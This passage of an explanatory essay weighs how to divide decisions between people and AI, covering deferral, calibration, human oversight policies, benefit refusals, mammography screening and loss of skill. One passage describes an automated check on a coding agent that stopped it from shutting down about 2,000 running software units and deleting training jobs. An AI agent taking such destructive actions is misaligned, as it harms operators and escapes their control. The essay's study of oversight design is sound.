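Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one. It also saved time. People spent about 45 seconds per statement when they judged every one with the AI's help, but 16 seconds on average when they judged just the uncertain ones without it. Showing them the AI's assessment of those uncertain statements made no detectable difference. But where a law or policy requires a person to decide every case, showing the assessment is worthwhile, since it raised accuracy by more than three points.

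People may add less to accuracy as models improve. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of cases would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. However, the participants had no special training, and professional fact-checkers might add more.

Less direct evidence also favours dividing the work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI from 420 papers. As in the researchers' earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

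### What the model has to know about itself

All these schemes need a model whose confidence indicates how likely it is to be wrong. That confidence should be *calibrated*, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines to mean that predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. If a model decides 800 cases without human review, each with 98% confidence, it should make about 16 mistakes. If it is really right only 92% of the time, it will make about 64.

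*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that uses cases with known answers, rather than relying on the model's confidence alone, to work out which possible answers to keep so that the right one is included, say, 95% of the time. If only one answer remains, the program accepts it. If several remain, it picks an expert who is good at telling them apart. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the rate may be much lower for an unusual group of patients. It also holds only if new cases resemble the ones with known answers, and a new scanner or disease could break that assumption without lowering the model's confidence.

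An organisation that assigns cases this way therefore needs people to check a random sample of the cases the model kept. Otherwise, if a fault makes the model confidently wrong, the people who might notice the fault won't see the cases it affects.

### Whether a person should have the last word

The calculations so far treat human authority as a way to prevent errors. People disagree about how well it does that and whether that is its only purpose.

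Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies assume, so the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use. An agency can then adopt an algorithm it would not trust to work alone by adding a person to oversee it.

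One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. The score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to change some, the judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

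Human oversight can also shift blame onto the person closest to the decision. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective might well have done better, but the chief and the companies that supplied the system had more influence over whether such arrests would happen.

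Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would publish evidence that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision, and that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm's use. Green would rule out some uses however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, Green would leave decisions mainly to an algorithm only if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people would decide without it. In the remaining cases, people would decide with an algorithm's help only where research shows that it improves the result.

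Defenders of human oversight point to errors that staff catch, as call workers did in Allegheny County. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study but considers it an exception. Judges may also know things that a risk score leaves out, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo as examples. They add that fatigue or a defendant's manner can mislead a judge. They find little evidence on when judges' overrides help or harm, so a general conclusion either way is hard to justify.

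The Allegheny evidence is compatible with Green's proposal, which would require agencies to produce evidence of this kind. A stronger objection is that this requirement could delay a system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would assist. Green replies that an agency can improve its decisions in other ways while it waits. Whether that is enough depends on how bad the agency's present decisions are, so it should measure their quality too.

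Others value human authority even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate. A person can take responsibility for a decision, explain it to the individual it affects and listen to an objection. Green cites Binns's argument that justice in individual cases needs human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context, as well as research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. This view doesn't imply that a person should make every decision, and Green also cites Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

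If an algorithm alone would wrongly refuse 50 applicants in 1,000 and an algorithm with a caseworker would wrongly refuse 60, giving everyone a human decision means ten more wrongful refusals. Some people would accept that, particularly if the caseworker can explain the refusals and correct them quickly. But a right to a human decision doesn't justify adding a caseworker who signs 50 refusals in a minute, because applicants then bear the extra errors without anyone considering their cases.

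The opposite view is that human review of a reliable system mostly adds errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) supports this view with a theoretical model of people who, like the radiologists, count shared information twice. In this model, a good enough AI does better alone than with a person. If the two have largely the same information, the AI only has to be better than the person, but if the person knows more that the AI doesn't, it has to be better by some margin. This is a reason to ask what an overseer can find out independently before asking how carefully they look.

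Green and those who favor more automation agree that a weak system should be improved or withdrawn, and that requiring a person to sign off on its outputs won't fix it. They disagree most about decisions where accuracy isn't the only aim.

### Who should hold the authority

People other than the AI's direct user can also have authority over its outputs. Gaube and colleagues recommend spreading oversight across several people. In their hospital example, a radiologist judges each scan, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the AI's performance. The table compares five possible holders of authority.

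| Who | What they can see | What pressure they are under |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line user | The case and often the person concerned, but few other cases | Caseload, targets, and blame for a wrong override |
| Independent second reviewer | The file, without the first decision if the review is blind | Limited time, and reluctance to contradict a colleague |
| Supervisor who can suspend the system | Patterns across cases and staff | Budgets, deadlines, and having backed the system |
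| Body outside the organisation | Records from several organisations, usually after the event | Few staff, politics, and reliance on what the organisation discloses |
| Affected person, through appeal | Their own circumstances and the harm done | Lack of time, money or knowledge of how the system works |

Front-line users are in the best position to correct a single output because they can ask a question or examine the patient, but they can't easily tell when a system has deteriorated. If the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, a caseworker who handles 50 cases a week and notices every error will see about three a week instead of one. She would also see three or more in about 8% of weeks at the old rate, just by chance. A supervisor who receives reports from 20 caseworkers like her will see about 60 errors instead of 20, an increase that chance would almost never produce.

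The supervisor, however, may have the most to lose from admitting that the system is faulty, because suspending it creates a backlog and raises the question of who approved the system. The power to suspend is therefore safer with someone whose targets do not depend on keeping the system running, such as a hospital's safety officer. That person needs a manual procedure to fall back on, because without one, suspending the system will seem worse than leaving almost any fault in place.

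A second reviewer who sees the same file and AI recommendation as the first may repeat the first one's mistake. A reviewer who has not seen the recommendation is more independent but takes longer, so it makes sense to use such reviewers for a random sample of decisions and for those that would do the most harm if wrong.

An outside body can refuse permission for a project without endangering one of its own. Green describes an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Councillors cannot check individual outputs, but they can decide whether the city should use the technology at all, which a police officer reviewing a possible match cannot. Councillors depend on the department's own account unless they can also demand data or pay for an independent test.

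Appeals can reveal errors that everyone else missed, but Green points out that the injured person has to do the work and that a remedy may come only after the harm. Appeals are therefore useful alongside other forms of authority but a poor replacement for them. They are most useful when the organisation explains its decisions, continues payments during the appeal where it can, and reports the errors it finds to whoever maintains the system.

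### A shell command, a benefit refusal and a cancer screen

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) assigns AI an autonomous, assistive or adversarial role according to a task's risk and complexity. Reversibility, the time available and the relative skill of people and machines also matter.

| | Shell command | Benefit refusal | Cancer screen |
|---|---|---|---|
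| Stakes | Usually trivial, occasionally disastrous | A household's income or home | A missed cancer, or needless tests and worry |
| Reversibility | Depends on the command | Back payments restore money but can't undo an eviction | Doctors may find a missed cancer later, when it is harder to treat |
| Time available | Seconds | Days or weeks | Days |
| Ease of checking | Hard without knowing the system | Fairly easy if the reviewer can contact the applicant | Hard, and a missed cancer may take two years to appear |
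| Relative skill | The automated check did better in Anthropic's test | Depends on the rule and the tool | Radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs without it |

The stakes of shell commands vary so much that a single policy makes little sense. Anthropic grades the harm an agent can do from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. In one internal incident, the automated check stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and delete model-training jobs that were using hundreds of processors.

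Making a command reversible is often better than having someone review it. If backups cut the damage in the earlier example from $10,000 to $100, human review prevents only 3 cents of harm per action and is no longer worth its cost. For actions that nobody can undo, a company can require more than a click. For example, Anthropic designed its check never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. People are then most useful for setting the agent's direction and deciding on the few irreversible steps.

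A reviewer has more time to consider a benefit refusal and can learn something new by phoning the applicant. The case for human authority is therefore much stronger, especially when applying the rule takes judgement, such as deciding whether someone had a good reason to miss an appointment. Software should check whether an applicant's income is below a fixed limit, with a person available to correct the income figure.

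An agency could also let the system approve clear cases and send every possible refusal to a caseworker. If 7,000 of 10,000 applications are clear approvals, staff who had eight minutes for each application would have nearly 27 minutes for each of the remaining 3,000. The agency would still have to check a sample of the approvals, because a mistaken payment can also harm the person who receives it if the agency later demands the money back.

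The best evidence on cancer screening is the large Swedish trial mentioned earlier. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's scan. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists still made the final decision, but the AI's score determined how many of them read each scan.

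*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that this arrangement detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the usual method. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. An earlier analysis found that the AI arrangement cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*).

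Both news reports also mention a 12% fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the margin of error runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial shows that the new arrangement is not much worse on this measure, but not whether it is better.

These results support dropping the second reader for most scans. They don't show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. They also qualify Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that doctors and AI should rarely work on the same case, since the Swedish radiologists worked with AI on the same scans and the programme found more cancers.

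### Loss of skill as a growing cost

All of these comparisons describe people at one moment. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* points out that standard learning to defer assumes an expert's ability never changes. But assigning routine cases to the AI changes what the expert practises, and Bainbridge's argument implies that the expert may get worse.

An assignment of cases that was right at the start can slowly become wrong as the person handling them loses skill. A program that doesn't detect the decline will keep sending that person cases they can no longer handle as well. If it does detect the decline, it will send fewer cases, which leaves the person with even less practice.

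The savings from automation appear at once, but the harm from lost skill may stay hidden until the system fails. Suppose automating routine cases saves an office $50,000 a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that the system fails and staff have to take over. If each year without practice adds $100,000 to the harm from a failure, the expected cost of lost skill is $10,000 in the first year, $20,000 in the second and so on. The yearly savings exceed this cost until the fifth year, when the two are equal. By the end of the ninth year, the total expected cost equals the total savings. Real skills won't decline in such a straight line, but a one-year pilot would still miss the problem.

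Experiments provide little evidence about how fast this happens. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects how well people learn or retain skills. The Swedish trial enrolled women over about 20 months, probably too short a period to show whether radiologists who read far fewer scans become worse at reading them. It also can't show how well new radiologists will learn if they read fewer scans than their teachers did.

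An office can slow the loss by giving staff a random share of the cases that the AI could handle. If it automates 10,000 cases a year and sends 5% of them to people at $10 each, this costs $5,000, a tenth of the savings in the example. These cases also provide the random check on confident errors that any such system needs, and they show whether the staff's own accuracy is changing. The share needed to keep staff in practice probably differs from job to job, so the office would have to test its staff regularly and raise the share if their results got worse.
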